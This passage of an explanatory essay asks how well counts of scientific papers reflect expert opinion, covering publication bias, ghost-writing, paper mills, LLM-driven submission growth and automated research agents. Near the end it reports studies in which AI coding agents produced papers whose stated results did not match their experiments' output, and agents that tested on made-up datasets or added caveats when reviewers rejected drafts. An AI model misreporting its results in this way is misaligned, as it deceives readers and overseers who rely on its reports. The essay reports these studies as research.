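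Unpublished results distort the total more. Suppose 100 teams test a drug that does nothing, and five find a benefit by chance. If journals publish all five of these results and five of the other 95, a reader will find five papers for the drug and five against it. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal articles with the trials that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive, but 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive in the journals. Most of the unfavourable trials were never published, and 11 others were published in a way that suggested a benefit.

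Even if journals published everything, vote counting could give the wrong answer. This method sorts studies by whether they found a statistically significant effect and goes with the largest group. In 1985 Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin showed that it can fail when studies have low power, meaning that each has only a small chance of detecting a real effect. Viechtbauer (2016) summarises their result as showing that, as the number of such studies grows, vote counting fails to find an effect that exists.

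Suppose a pesticide harms bees, but each field trial is so small that it has only a 30% chance of finding significant harm. The probability that more than half the trials find it is about 5% with 10 trials, under 2% with 20, and about 1 in 100,000 with 100. A councillor who went by the majority of trials would therefore become more certain that the pesticide is safe as the evidence of harm accumulated. A meta-analysis, which combines the measurements from all the trials, would find significant harm more than 99% of the time with just 10 of them.

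Vote counting can also show an effect that isn't there. *Why vote-counting is bad* describes a case with three studies. Two found significant effects but had 50 participants between them, while the third had 550 and found almost nothing. *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2019), a chapter in Cochrane's handbook for writing medical reviews, calls vote counting based on statistical significance "unacceptable".

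The climate counts avoid this problem because they sorted papers by the position their authors took, and an author can consider evidence from outside her own study. A tool that sorts papers by their individual findings is more vulnerable to it.

### Do dependent opinions add anything?

Papers that rely on one another raise the question of whether agreement is evidence when it comes from a shared source. Goldman and critics such as David Coady, who wrote *When experts disagree*, differ on this question. Jennifer Lackey's *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) takes the criticism of Goldman further. It distinguishes people who accept a source blindly from people who rely on it but watch for signs that it is wrong. If several people of the second kind get a belief from the same source, their agreement is still some evidence for it, because each of them could have rejected it.

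Goldman's ratio can be used to calculate how much. Suppose a researcher who builds on an earlier paper rejects it 30% of the time if it is wrong and 5% of the time if it is right. The likelihood ratio of her acceptance is 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.36, which is weak evidence that the paper is right. If ten researchers accept the paper and each had an independent chance of spotting an error, the combined ratio is 1.36 to the tenth power, or about 21. But if all ten would notice or miss the same things, because they had the same training and read the same summary, the combined ratio is still 1.36.

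Goldman, Coady and Lackey could all accept this arithmetic. They disagree about how common blind followers are and whether those followers' opinions should count separately. In a scientific literature, the answer depends on what later authors do with earlier work. A chemist whose experiment depends on a published reaction will usually find out if the reaction doesn't work, while an author who mentions a finding in an introduction may never test it, yet a paper count gives both of their papers the same weight.

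### When somebody could afford the papers

The cost of producing papers did not deter companies that stood to gain millions from a favourable literature. In 1954, after studies linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. Over the following decades they spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research. Much of it was competent work by university scientists, often on other possible causes of disease, and it helped the companies claim that whether smoking caused lung cancer was still an open question.

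Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero measured the effect of industry ties on one part of this literature in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). Of the 106 reviews they found, 39 (37%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 31 of the reviews, and 29 of those found no harm. Only 10 of the other 75 did. A reader who counted all the reviews would have seen a real controversy, with nearly three times the rate of dissent found among authors without industry ties.

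Companies can achieve something similar without corrupting any scientist. James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner modelled this in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020). Scientists in the model test whether a new option works better than an old one, share their results and update their beliefs. Policymakers watch the results but run no tests. A propagandist who wants them to prefer the old option can run studies and release only the favourable ones, or pass on favourable results that independent scientists obtained by chance. Every study is genuine in both cases, but policymakers can still become confident of the wrong answer while the scientists converge on the right one.

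Small studies make the propagandist's work easier. Suppose the new option succeeds 60% of the time and the old one 50%. A study that tests the new option on 10 cases has about a 17% chance of producing four or fewer successes, which would make the new option look worse than the old one. A company that can afford 1,000 cases could run 100 such studies and publish about 17 that favour the old option. If each study needed 100 cases, the company could run only 10, and probably none would favour the old option. The total cost is the same either way, so the policymakers' protection comes from the size of each study.

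Companies have also written papers for others to sign. In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review concluding that glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, posed no health risk to humans. In emails released in American lawsuits in 2017, a Monsanto scientist suggested that the company write parts of a new paper for outside experts to edit and sign, and recalled that it had handled the 2000 review this way. Monsanto denied ghost-writing the review, and its owner Bayer has said that the review's acknowledgements disclosed the company's role.

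Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes found in *The Afterlife of a Ghost-written Paper* (2025) that the review had become one of the most cited papers on glyphosate, and that researchers kept citing it after 2017, mostly without mentioning the emails. The journal retracted it in late 2025. Its reasons included the undisclosed part that Monsanto employees appeared to have played and the review's reliance on the company's unpublished studies. The retraction does not show that glyphosate is dangerous, and regulators had other evidence besides this review. But for 25 years, anyone counting reviews would have counted it as the independent judgement of three scientists.

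### Paper mills before ChatGPT

Individuals without a company's budget could also buy papers. A paper mill is a business that sells fabricated or formulaic papers, or places on their author lists, usually to researchers who need publications for a job or promotion. Mills kept their costs low by reusing templates, images and text, so the imitation cost of a paper had fallen well below the cost of research before LLMs could write papers.

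In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (*PNAS*, 2025), Reese Richardson and colleagues found that the number of suspected paper-mill products had been doubling about every 1.5 years, compared with about 15 years for scientific papers as a whole. Retractions were doubling about every 3.3 years, so they were falling further behind the suspected fraud. Some of the fraud depended on cooperative editors. At *PLOS ONE*, a small group of editors had handled 1.3% of the journal's papers but 30% of the papers it later retracted.

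These counts cover only papers that someone had already found suspicious, so part of the growth may reflect closer inspection. The mills' customers want a publication and seldom care what it concludes, so fake papers are unlikely to favor one side of a public controversy. Fake papers do more damage to narrow topics. If a gene has appeared in only a dozen papers on cancer, four fabricated ones can make it look as if several laboratories have confirmed its role.

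### Where counts tracked expert opinion

Before generative AI, paper counts matched expert opinion best in climate science. Thousands of researchers in many countries, with many different funders, contributed to that literature, and the people who counted the papers classified them by their authors' positions instead of adding up significant results. The same conditions probably hold for other large fields with a settled central theory, though few of them have had both a paper count and a survey of experts.

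Counts were much less accurate where one industry paid for a large share of the work or where journals preferred positive results. Even there, they usually distorted the size of the majority more than which side held it. Most reviews found passive smoking harmful, and later analyses that included the unpublished antidepressant trials still found the drugs somewhat better than a placebo. Before generative AI, the councillor's 200 papers to 10 would therefore have been fair evidence of what toxicologists thought, provided that the work came from many laboratories and the manufacturer had not paid for most of it, but a split of 12 to 8 would have been very weak evidence.

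## What has cheap writing done to the number of papers and to prose as a sign of quality?

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 let anyone with an internet connection produce fluent scientific prose with little effort. If the effort of writing a paper used to keep weak work out of the literature, the number of papers should have grown faster since then, and good prose should have become weaker evidence of good research. Researchers have tested both predictions with data from preprint servers, a journal and an online job market.

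### How fast are submissions growing?

arXiv has taken in preprints since 1991 and publishes its own counts. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly number took eight years to double and then only two years to nearly double again. In October 2026 it reached about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), although arXiv had just limited each submitter to two papers a month.

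Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) reports that arXiv received 270,685 submissions from January to September 2026, 30% more than in the same months of 2025 and more than twice the 123,523 it received in all of 2017. If that total uses arXiv's own definition, arXiv averaged about 28,800 submissions a month from January to August, and September exceeded that average by 40%.

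Such counts are easy to get wrong. Woit (2026), in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, first reported that the number of January papers in theoretical high-energy physics had risen from 659 to 1,137 in a year. A reader pointed out that the search had probably used the date of each paper's last revision. Authors often revise a paper after posting it, which moves it to a later month, and the newest papers have not had time to move. Counted by original posting date, the number rose from 544 to 617, or 13%.

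### How much of the growth comes from AI?

arXiv was growing before LLMs, as more researchers and more fields began to use it. Between September 2016 and September 2024 its submissions rose by about 9.6% a year. At that rate they would have reached about 24,700 in September 2026, so about 15,700 submissions, or 39% of the actual number, lie above the old trend.

This estimate of AI's share is rough. It may be too low, because the old trend already includes nearly two years of ChatGPT. It may also be too high, because AI has become a much more popular research subject, which adds papers whether or not AI helps write them. The Insider (2026), a Russian news site, reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold in two years while those to the other sections doubled. Since the total slightly less than doubled, both figures can be right only if authors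 now list more papers under several sections.

Growth in the number of researchers cannot explain the whole increase, since Boboris also reports a sharp rise in submissions per author at open repositories. The Insider quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors submits many poor papers.

An economist who blogs as paulgp doubts that economics has had a surge in papers. Most series were already growing before LLMs, so he asks whether they have grown faster since 2024.

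| New papers | Growth per year, 2022–2024 | Growth per year, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, economics | 14% | 19% |
| arXiv, statistics | 9% | 14% |
| arXiv, machine learning | 18% | 18% |
| National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) | 5% | 9% |

Only NBER affiliates can post papers in its series, so newcomers probably don't account for the series' faster growth. At SSRN, the main preprint server for social science, annual growth rose from about 5% to about 10%, but paulgp worked this out from a few archived web pages and calls it his weakest evidence. The *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, received fewer submissions in 2025 than in 2018.

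arXiv's near-doubling in two years amounts to about 40% a year, far more than any of these figures. Part of the gap may come from what each author compares. Boboris sets one September against another across the whole of arXiv, and September 2026 was unusually high, while paulgp looks at only three of its fields. Even so, steady growth in machine learning is hard to square with a sixfold rise in the neighbouring AI section, unless many authors have switched from one section to the other.

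### Do authors write more papers with an LLM?

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) followed individual authors, because the total number of papers cannot show whether using an LLM makes a particular author write more. It covered about 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, SSRN and bioRxiv, a server for biology.

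To detect LLM use, Kusumegi and colleagues measured how often each word appeared in abstracts from before 2023, then had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rewrite those abstracts and measured the word frequencies again. They classified a later abstract as LLM-assisted if its words resembled the rewritten versions closely enough, and counted an author as an adopter from her first such paper onwards. They left out the core AI fields, which were growing quickly anyway, and compared each adopter's monthly output with that of similar authors who had not adopted LLMs.

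After adoption, output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, relative to those other authors. The gains ranged from 23.7% for arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3% for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia.

Faster writing alone probably could not produce gains this large. In the earlier example, a paper took 400 hours of research and 100 hours of writing, so removing the writing altogether would let an author produce only 25% more papers. For faster writing to raise output by 36%, writing would have to make up at least 27% of the work, and for a rise of 60%, at least 37%. LLMs may also have sped up coding and analysis, or authors may have put less research into each paper.

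The estimates could also be too high. Authors choose whether and when to adopt an LLM, and those who do may have been about to publish more anyway. Authors who post more papers also have more chances to be flagged by the detector. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that adoption may depend on productivity and do not claim to have shown causation. They ran their detector only on abstracts, and it cannot tell which co-author used the LLM and misses heavily edited text. Undetected LLM users in the comparison group would instead make the measured gain too small.

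The total number of papers can grow slowly even if authors who adopt LLMs write many more. If a quarter of authors adopted LLMs and each wrote 36% more papers, the total would rise by 9%. The data also end in June 2024, before LLMs could reason at length or search the literature in depth, so they are weak evidence of how much more an author can produce with the systems of 2026.

None of these counts separates papers by their conclusions. If the councillor's 200 papers to 10 became 400 to 20, the comparison would mislead her no more than before. Growth is a problem for her only if one side grows faster than the other for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

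### Complex prose and weak papers

Editors and referees have often used prose as a shortcut, on the assumption that someone who describes a finding precisely has probably worked on it with care. Kusumegi and colleagues tested this with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which falls as sentences and words get longer:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Lower scores mean more complex prose. A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 60, while one with 25 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word scores about 21.

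The researchers measured quality by whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among preprints without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted ones. This reversal appeared on all three servers and remained after the researchers controlled for field and month. It also appeared when they measured syllables per word or promotional language instead.

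Publication by June 2024 is a crude measure of quality, since a paper posted that spring had little time to be published. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore also looked at the 7,243 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference that makes its referees' reports public even for rejected papers. They measured quality by the scores in about 28,000 reports and found the same reversal.

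The reversal could have happened even if LLMs don't make research worse. LLM prose tends to be complex, so the LLM-assisted papers with the most complex prose may be the ones whose authors left most of the writing to the LLM. If those authors also spent the least time on the research, complex prose would accompany weak research. Not all the changes were bad, since authors cited more books and slightly newer and less famous papers after adopting an LLM.

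A reader who cannot tell which papers involved an LLM can only judge polished, complex prose by how common it is among all good papers and all weak ones. Suppose that 60% of good papers and 30% of weak ones used to have such prose. Its presence would then have doubled the odds that a paper was good. If LLMs raise the shares to 80% and 75%, its presence multiplies those odds by only 1.07, so it is hardly evidence of quality.

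### What one journal received

Preprint servers do not show what journals reject, but the editors of *Organization Science*, a management journal, have opened their records. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. The detection program Pangram scored each abstract from 0 to 100% for the extent of AI writing. In a sample of 230 full manuscripts, those with high-scoring abstracts usually had a lot of AI writing throughout.

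The journal received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. The editors describe the earlier period as before ChatGPT, but it includes the first year after ChatGPT's release. If LLMs already added some submissions in that year, the increase over pre-ChatGPT levels was larger than 42%.

The number of submissions with little AI writing fell, while the number with more AI writing rose by a larger amount. Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI accounts for nearly all of the growth in submissions. But a paper its author would have written anyway moves from the first group to the second if an LLM writes the abstract. The same pattern could arise if more people had begun submitting for other reasons and most of them used LLMs.

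A comparison of business schools gives their conclusion some support. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking schools by their publications in a list of leading journals, and some schools then increased their output in those journals more than other schools did. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 of these schools with 48 that had responded less. After ChatGPT's release, the first group's submissions rose by about 0.1 papers a month per school relative to the second group's, or a little over one paper a year. The whole difference came from papers with AI scores above 15%. Authors seem to have used LLMs to write more where their employers rewarded publishing more papers.

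Abstracts also became harder to read, with their average Flesch score falling by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026. Abstracts with more AI writing used longer words and more jargon, but had fewer passive sentences, less hedging and more specific detail.

The editors rejected papers with a lot of AI writing much more often than the others:

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions since ChatGPT | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
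|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

These figures give a rough estimate of how well prose indicates quality, if we count a paper as good when it received an invitation to revise. Of the 485 papers that received one, 15 (3.1%) had scores above 70%, compared with 458 (10.8%) of the other 4,230. The likelihood ratio is about 0.29, so a reader who recognises heavy AI writing can cut the odds that a paper is good to less than a third of what they were. A score below 15% is much weaker evidence, since 68% of the good papers and 57% of the others had one, a ratio of only 1.18. Some of the 4,230 had no decision yet, but leaving them out barely changes either ratio.

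The calculation assumes that the editors judged quality correctly, but they may have rejected some papers because they disliked the prose. Gartenberg and colleagues found that AI writing still predicted rejection after they controlled for readability. They think it unlikely that the editors recognised most of it as AI writing at the time. If so, the editors must have noticed other weaknesses.

Some of these papers were published elsewhere after being rejected. Of the rejected papers with AI scores above 70%, 1.9% later appeared in a journal, compared with 0.8% of those with scores below 15%. These are only about 8 and 33 papers, and many others may still be under review elsewhere. None of the 8 appeared in a selective journal, so a councillor would include them in her total only if she counted papers outside the leading journals.

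To keep up, the journal increased its deputy editors from 6 to 11 and its active senior editors from about 30 to about 60, all of them volunteers. Some referees also used AI, and more than 30% of recent reviews show signs of it. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript and accounted for each referee's usual habits. Reviews with more AI writing were harder to read and focused more on theory and less on data. The AI writing had no detectable effect on which papers the editors rejected.

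### Thiel's reply

Thiel (2026, *In defense of more and better AI in the production and review*) shares the editors' concern about the number of submissions but disputes their reading of the evidence on quality. She first objects to the Flesch score, which she thinks measures how well a text suits Anglo-American tastes. A researcher trained in the German philosophical tradition may write long sentences about excellent ideas.

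The two studies give this objection some support. Kusumegi and colleagues treat complex prose as a traditional sign of merit, and found that papers written without LLMs were more likely to be published if their prose was complex. Gartenberg and colleagues treat complex prose as bad writing, and found that their journal was slightly less likely to reject readable papers at the first stage. Complex prose has apparently meant different things in different fields, so the fall in readability is weak evidence of worse research. The rejection rates are better evidence, because the people who made those decisions looked at the papers' content.

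Thiel also questions the boundary at 30%. An author can have an LLM write much of the text and still supply all the ideas, and the editors chose the cutoffs between the groups themselves. Thiel thinks the middle group, from 30% to 70%, contains serious work by people writing in a second language.

Her strongest evidence is in one of the editors' footnotes, which reports that when they compared papers by the same author, those with more AI writing were not significantly more likely to be rejected. Thiel concludes that the higher rejection rate is entirely due to who uses AI heavily. That goes somewhat further than the result allows, since a statistically insignificant estimate doesn't show that the effect is zero. Gartenberg and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of AI from the quality of the authors who rely on it.

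A reader who only wants to know whether a paper is good has little need to know why heavy AI writing is more common in weak ones. Heavy AI writing can be a bad sign even if it does a paper no harm, just as education in Spence's model is a good sign without making anyone more productive. But the sign will last only as long as weaker authors use LLMs more heavily than strong ones do and readers can recognise LLM writing.

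Thiel also proposes that journals train an AI co-editor to advise authors and distinguish unfamiliar prose from weak ideas. She argues that if uncontrolled AI reviews did not distort decisions, a transparent system might do even better. The evidence for this is thin, because the editors may have ignored the AI-written reviews.

### A job market where writing lost value

The economists Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how much readers valued good writing before LLMs made it easy to produce, which neither study of papers shows. *Making Talk Cheap* uses data from Freelancer.com, where employers choose among applicants for coding jobs who each send a short proposal and a price. The data cover about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. In April 2023 the site introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals.

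Galdin and Silbert had an LLM grade proposals on nine criteria. Five concerned the particular job, such as whether the applicant had read the details and understood the goal, and these counted double. The other four included relevant experience, clear English and a professional tone. A proposal that nearly copied another by the same applicant got no marks for tailoring. They also used the site's click records to see how long applicants took between opening the job and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

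Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as lowering her bid by about $26, on jobs with bids between $30 and $250. A given applicant's proposals scored higher when she spent more time on them. Higher scores also predicted that she would complete the job successfully if hired. The proposals thus worked much like education in Spence's model, even though each took only a minute or two.

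By the spring of 2024, the value of a one-standard-deviation increase in score had fallen to about $15. Because scores had also become more spread out, the value of a single point fell further, from about $9.20 to $3.30. Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, those with higher scores tended to have taken less time to write. Scores no longer predicted whether the applicant would complete the job. Meanwhile, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63.

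Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT, then removed the proposals to estimate the damage if writing lost all its value as a signal. Employers in the model then hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These results are simulated, and employers still gave the proposals some weight after ChatGPT.

Two other studies of job applications agree that cover letters became less informative. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), which also used data from Freelancer.com, found that the link between letters and callbacks weakened. Access to the AI tool made letters better tailored and raised the chance of a callback, and people who had written poorly before improved the most. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that weaker applicants improved their letters the most, but this did not get them more interviews, because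 LLMs mainly improved standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using LLMs, they valued good human-written letters more.

The loss of information probably carries over to scientific papers, but the size of the effect does not. A proposal of about 90 words contains little except a promise, whereas a paper also has methods and results that a competent reader can examine. Writing the prose was nearly all the work of a proposal but only a small part of the work of a paper. Some of the simulated harm also arises because able workers charge more and lose out when employers choose mainly on price, whereas researchers don't compete on price when they submit to journals.

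Before ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer.com paid for evidence that an applicant had thought about their particular job, but Galdin and Silbert found no significant value placed on general criteria such as clear English and a professional tone. Polish may always have been a weak signal there. The scientific equivalent of tailoring an application might be a discussion that deals with the awkward details of the data, which an outsider such as the councillor would struggle to recognise.

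### Writing in a second language

Prose was also an unfair signal of research ability, because writing fluent English takes some people much more work than others. Suppose a polished paper takes 100 hours to write for a strong researcher who grew up speaking English, 180 hours for an equally strong researcher who learned English later, and 200 hours for a weak researcher who grew up speaking it. If publication is worth 150 hours of work to each of them, only the first will write the paper, so the effort required excludes the weak researcher, as it should, but also excludes a strong one.

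An LLM that saves a second-language author 80 hours lets her publish a paper that readers gain from, but if it saves a weak researcher who is a native speaker the same amount of time, his paper gets published too. The LLM therefore corrects an error in the old signal but also weakens what was useful about it.

In each of the three archives, Kusumegi and colleagues found larger gains in output for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions than for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Names and institutions are a rough guide to first language, but we would expect this pattern if writing in English had been holding people back. Some of the extra papers since 2022 are therefore probably independent work that authors would once have published later or not at all. Including them makes a literature count more representative of what researchers think.

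AI writing has helped these authors less at *Organization Science*. Teams based entirely outside the main English-speaking countries were about 32 percentage points more likely to be rejected without review, even after Gartenberg and colleagues controlled for readability and AI writing. Using AI did not narrow the gap at that stage. Among papers that reached the referees, AI writing was associated with more rejections for other teams but not for these teams.

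If grammar had been the main obstacle, LLMs should have reduced the gap at the first stage. The editors mention topic, theory and methods as other possible causes. Thiel suggests that reviewers who complain about the writing often object to an unfamiliar way of building an argument, which an LLM may not change when it turns the author's thinking into English.

Treating AI-sounding prose as a mark against a paper could again be unfair to people writing in a second language. Thiel cites research in which detection programs wrongly flagged these writers more often than others. Gartenberg and colleagues tested one detector, Pangram, on texts from before ChatGPT and found little sign of this bias. Referees who have learned to distrust certain words and phrases have usually not checked their own judgement for it.

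## What do tables, datasets and proofs still show?

Whether a paper's results are harder to produce than fluent sentences, as an outsider might expect, depends on where the numbers came from. An author can run a standard analysis on public data, invent the data, collect new data, or repeat somebody else's study, and the councillor may see a similar table in every case. LLMs have made it much easier to analyse public data and to invent data. They help far less when a biologist has to place hives beside treated fields and wait a season, whether she is running the trial for the first time or repeating it.

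### One survey, thousands of papers

The US government's National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines about 10,000 people in each two-year cycle. Its latest release has more than 700 variables, and free software can load them directly into an analysis. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* argues that such a respected source gives a paper "instant credibility", although anyone in any country can download the data.

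Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 NHANES papers from about a decade that link a single predictor, such as vitamin D, to a single health condition. Journals published roughly 4 a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. ChatGPT came out too late to explain the rise in 2022. Automated data access and paper mills probably contributed to it.

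Most of these papers followed the same formula, reporting how strongly one predictor was associated with one condition after adjusting for factors such as age, sex and smoking. Depression and heart disease have many interacting causes, so a predictor that seems to matter on its own may only reflect the effect of another factor.

The recipe can also produce a very large number of papers. Seven hundred variables form 244,650 pairs. Even if no two variables were related, about 12,000 of those pairs would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

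Suchak and colleagues illustrated the problem with 28 papers that each reported a different association with depression or repeated an earlier one. They treated the papers as one set of tests and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false findings. It adjusts each p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no association, as follows:

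adjusted p = p × m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) / i

Here m is the number of tests and i is the result's rank, starting from the smallest p-value. With 28 tests, the sum in brackets is about 3.93. The 15th smallest p-value was 0.008, which becomes 0.008 × 28 × 3.93 / 15, or about 0.059, above the 0.05 threshold. Only 13 of the 28 associations remained significant after the correction. Suchak and colleagues concede that the right number of tests is debatable. The correction is strict, but other associations may have been tested and never published, and counting those would make it stricter.

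Authors can also choose which survey years to use. Of 14 papers on one index of inflammation, only 4 used all the years available. One paper linked the index to diabetes using data from 2003 to 2018, and another did so using data from 2017 to 2020, although NHANES had diabetes data from 1999 to 2020.

Such choices can remove most of a result's value as evidence. Suppose a test detects a real association 80% of the time and reports one 5% of the time when none exists. If the author runs it once, a significant result has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. If she tries 20 independent combinations of years and age groups and reports the best, she will find something significant 64% of the time when there is no association and almost always when there is one. The ratio falls to about 1.6. Real subsets overlap, so the loss would be smaller, but a reader who sees only the published combination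 can't tell how much smaller.

### Six papers about the same people

*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,465 NHANES papers and classed 411 as redundant, meaning another paper had analysed the same predictor and outcome in essentially the same population. The 411 papers covered only 156 distinct questions, so counting them overstates the number of separate findings by a factor of 2.6. Redundant papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while NHANES papers as a whole roughly doubled. In one year, journals published six papers on chronic kidney disease and the "oxidative balance score", a measure of diet and lifestyle.

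The 12% redundancy rate may not hold for all NHANES research, because Maupin and colleagues based their search partly on topics already associated with paper mills. They would also have missed duplicates with well-disguised titles.

Six analyses of one survey give little more information than one because they share its sampling error. Suppose each paper's result equals the true effect plus an error from the survey's sample, with variance 1, and an error from the author's choices, with variance 0.25. The average of six papers on six separate surveys has a variance of 1.25 / 6, or 0.21. The average of six papers on the same survey has a variance of 1 + 0.25 / 6, or 1.04, because averaging reduces only the second error. Those six papers are therefore as precise as 1.25 / 1.04, or 1.2, papers on separate surveys, and adding more papers on the same survey could never raise that figure above 1.25.

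NHANES recruits new participants for every cycle, so papers on entirely different years have separate samples, but they can still make the same mistake about causes. Three papers reported that people with low vitamin D were more likely to be depressed. A more thorough analysis of NHANES found that the association disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and access to food. Maupin and colleagues found 30 citations to the three simpler papers and 2 to the thorough one. They expect many readers outside the field to judge the weight of the evidence by the numbers of papers and citations, as the councillor would.

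Meta-analysts can check for duplicated data. *Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy for Anxiety, Depressive Symptoms and Psychological Distress*, a meta-analysis of trials in women with breast cancer, compared the means and standard deviations in every pair of reports and excluded one report because many of its figures matched another's to two decimal places. A tool that only counts papers would have included both. The reviewers did not ask the authors for an explanation, so the duplication is only suspected.

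### Inventing the numbers

Maupin and colleagues also tested how easily someone could manufacture another NHANES paper. They had LLMs reword three published papers, then changed the numbers, with an LLM or by hand, to look like results from a slightly different sample. Each manuscript took about two hours. iThenticate, a program that compares wording with published text, matched no more than 5% of any manuscript to a single source, which is too little to raise an automatic warning. Three manuscripts are too few to show how often such fakes would succeed, and the team did not test whether referees would accept them.

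A complete dataset is harder to fake than a table, because a reader can check it for relationships that the forger forgot. In *Large Language Model Advanced Data Analysis Abuse to Create a Fake Data Set in Medical Research* (2023), Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare had GPT-4 invent records for hundreds of eyes that favoured one type of corneal transplant over another. Two specialists who examined the records at *Nature*'s request found patients whose names did not fit their recorded sex, too many ages ending in 7 or 8, and no correlation between measurements taken before and after surgery.

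A forger with a newer model could run the same checks and correct the file before submitting it. Inventing records that pass a specialist's inspection probably still takes some skill. But authors often publish no raw data, in which case a forger only has to invent the table.

### What does an automated paper cost?

Several projects in 2026 had AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) run real experiments and write complete papers about them. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the Fully Automated Research System, which produced the 166 papers mentioned earlier. Separate agents proposed a hypothesis, planned the experiments, ran them and wrote up the results. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three ordinary coding agents a topic and brief instructions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis,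 Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors then used them to judge the results.

| Project | Papers | Cost per paper | Good enough for a leading conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 166 | about $1,120 | 2 of the 95 with at least two reviews |
| Zhang and colleagues | 117 | about $9 | none |
| Kirgis and colleagues | 2 | under $1,500 in model fees, plus computing | none |

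Volunteer reviewers rated the FARS papers higher for presentation (an average of 2.46 out of 4) than for soundness (2.15) or contribution (2.00). They could inspect each project's code and logs, and reported integrity problems in 39 of 140 papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and two of the reviewers were developers of the system, so this was not an independent conference review.

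Zhang and colleagues measured how much a reader misses by seeing only the manuscript. An AI reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave papers by one agent, Claude Code, an average of 5.45 out of 10. The same reviewer gave human submissions to a leading machine-learning conference an average of 5.34 if they had been rejected and 5.59 if they had been accepted. Other AI reviewers, which could also see the code and logs, scored Claude Code's papers 0.85 lower, though part of that drop may come from using different reviewers. The researchers' own inspection provides stronger evidence. They found that reported results did not match the experiment's output in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's.

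The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were more honest. Given six days, they completed all the engineering and proposed hypotheses much like those of the original authors. But they tested these on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, and gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. When their own AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of designing better experiments. The original authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6. One of them objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

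Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way. A second model was tried on one of the questions and failed in a similar way. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

Agents that fail in this way would bias a literature count toward finding no effect. A small experiment will usually miss a real effect, so an agent that runs many of them and reports the results honestly will produce many papers that find nothing. If agents did this for the pesticide, the councillor's 10 papers reporting no harm could become 300.

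Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Science or Slop?*, looked for weaknesses that a reader could detect in the manuscript. They paired 390 AI-generated papers with human-written papers on the same problems and scored both for six defects in how their parts connected, such as claims with nothing leading up to them and tables of averages without a concrete example. The combined score correctly identified the AI paper in 85.9% of pairs, compared with 68.7% for the best detector based only on wording.

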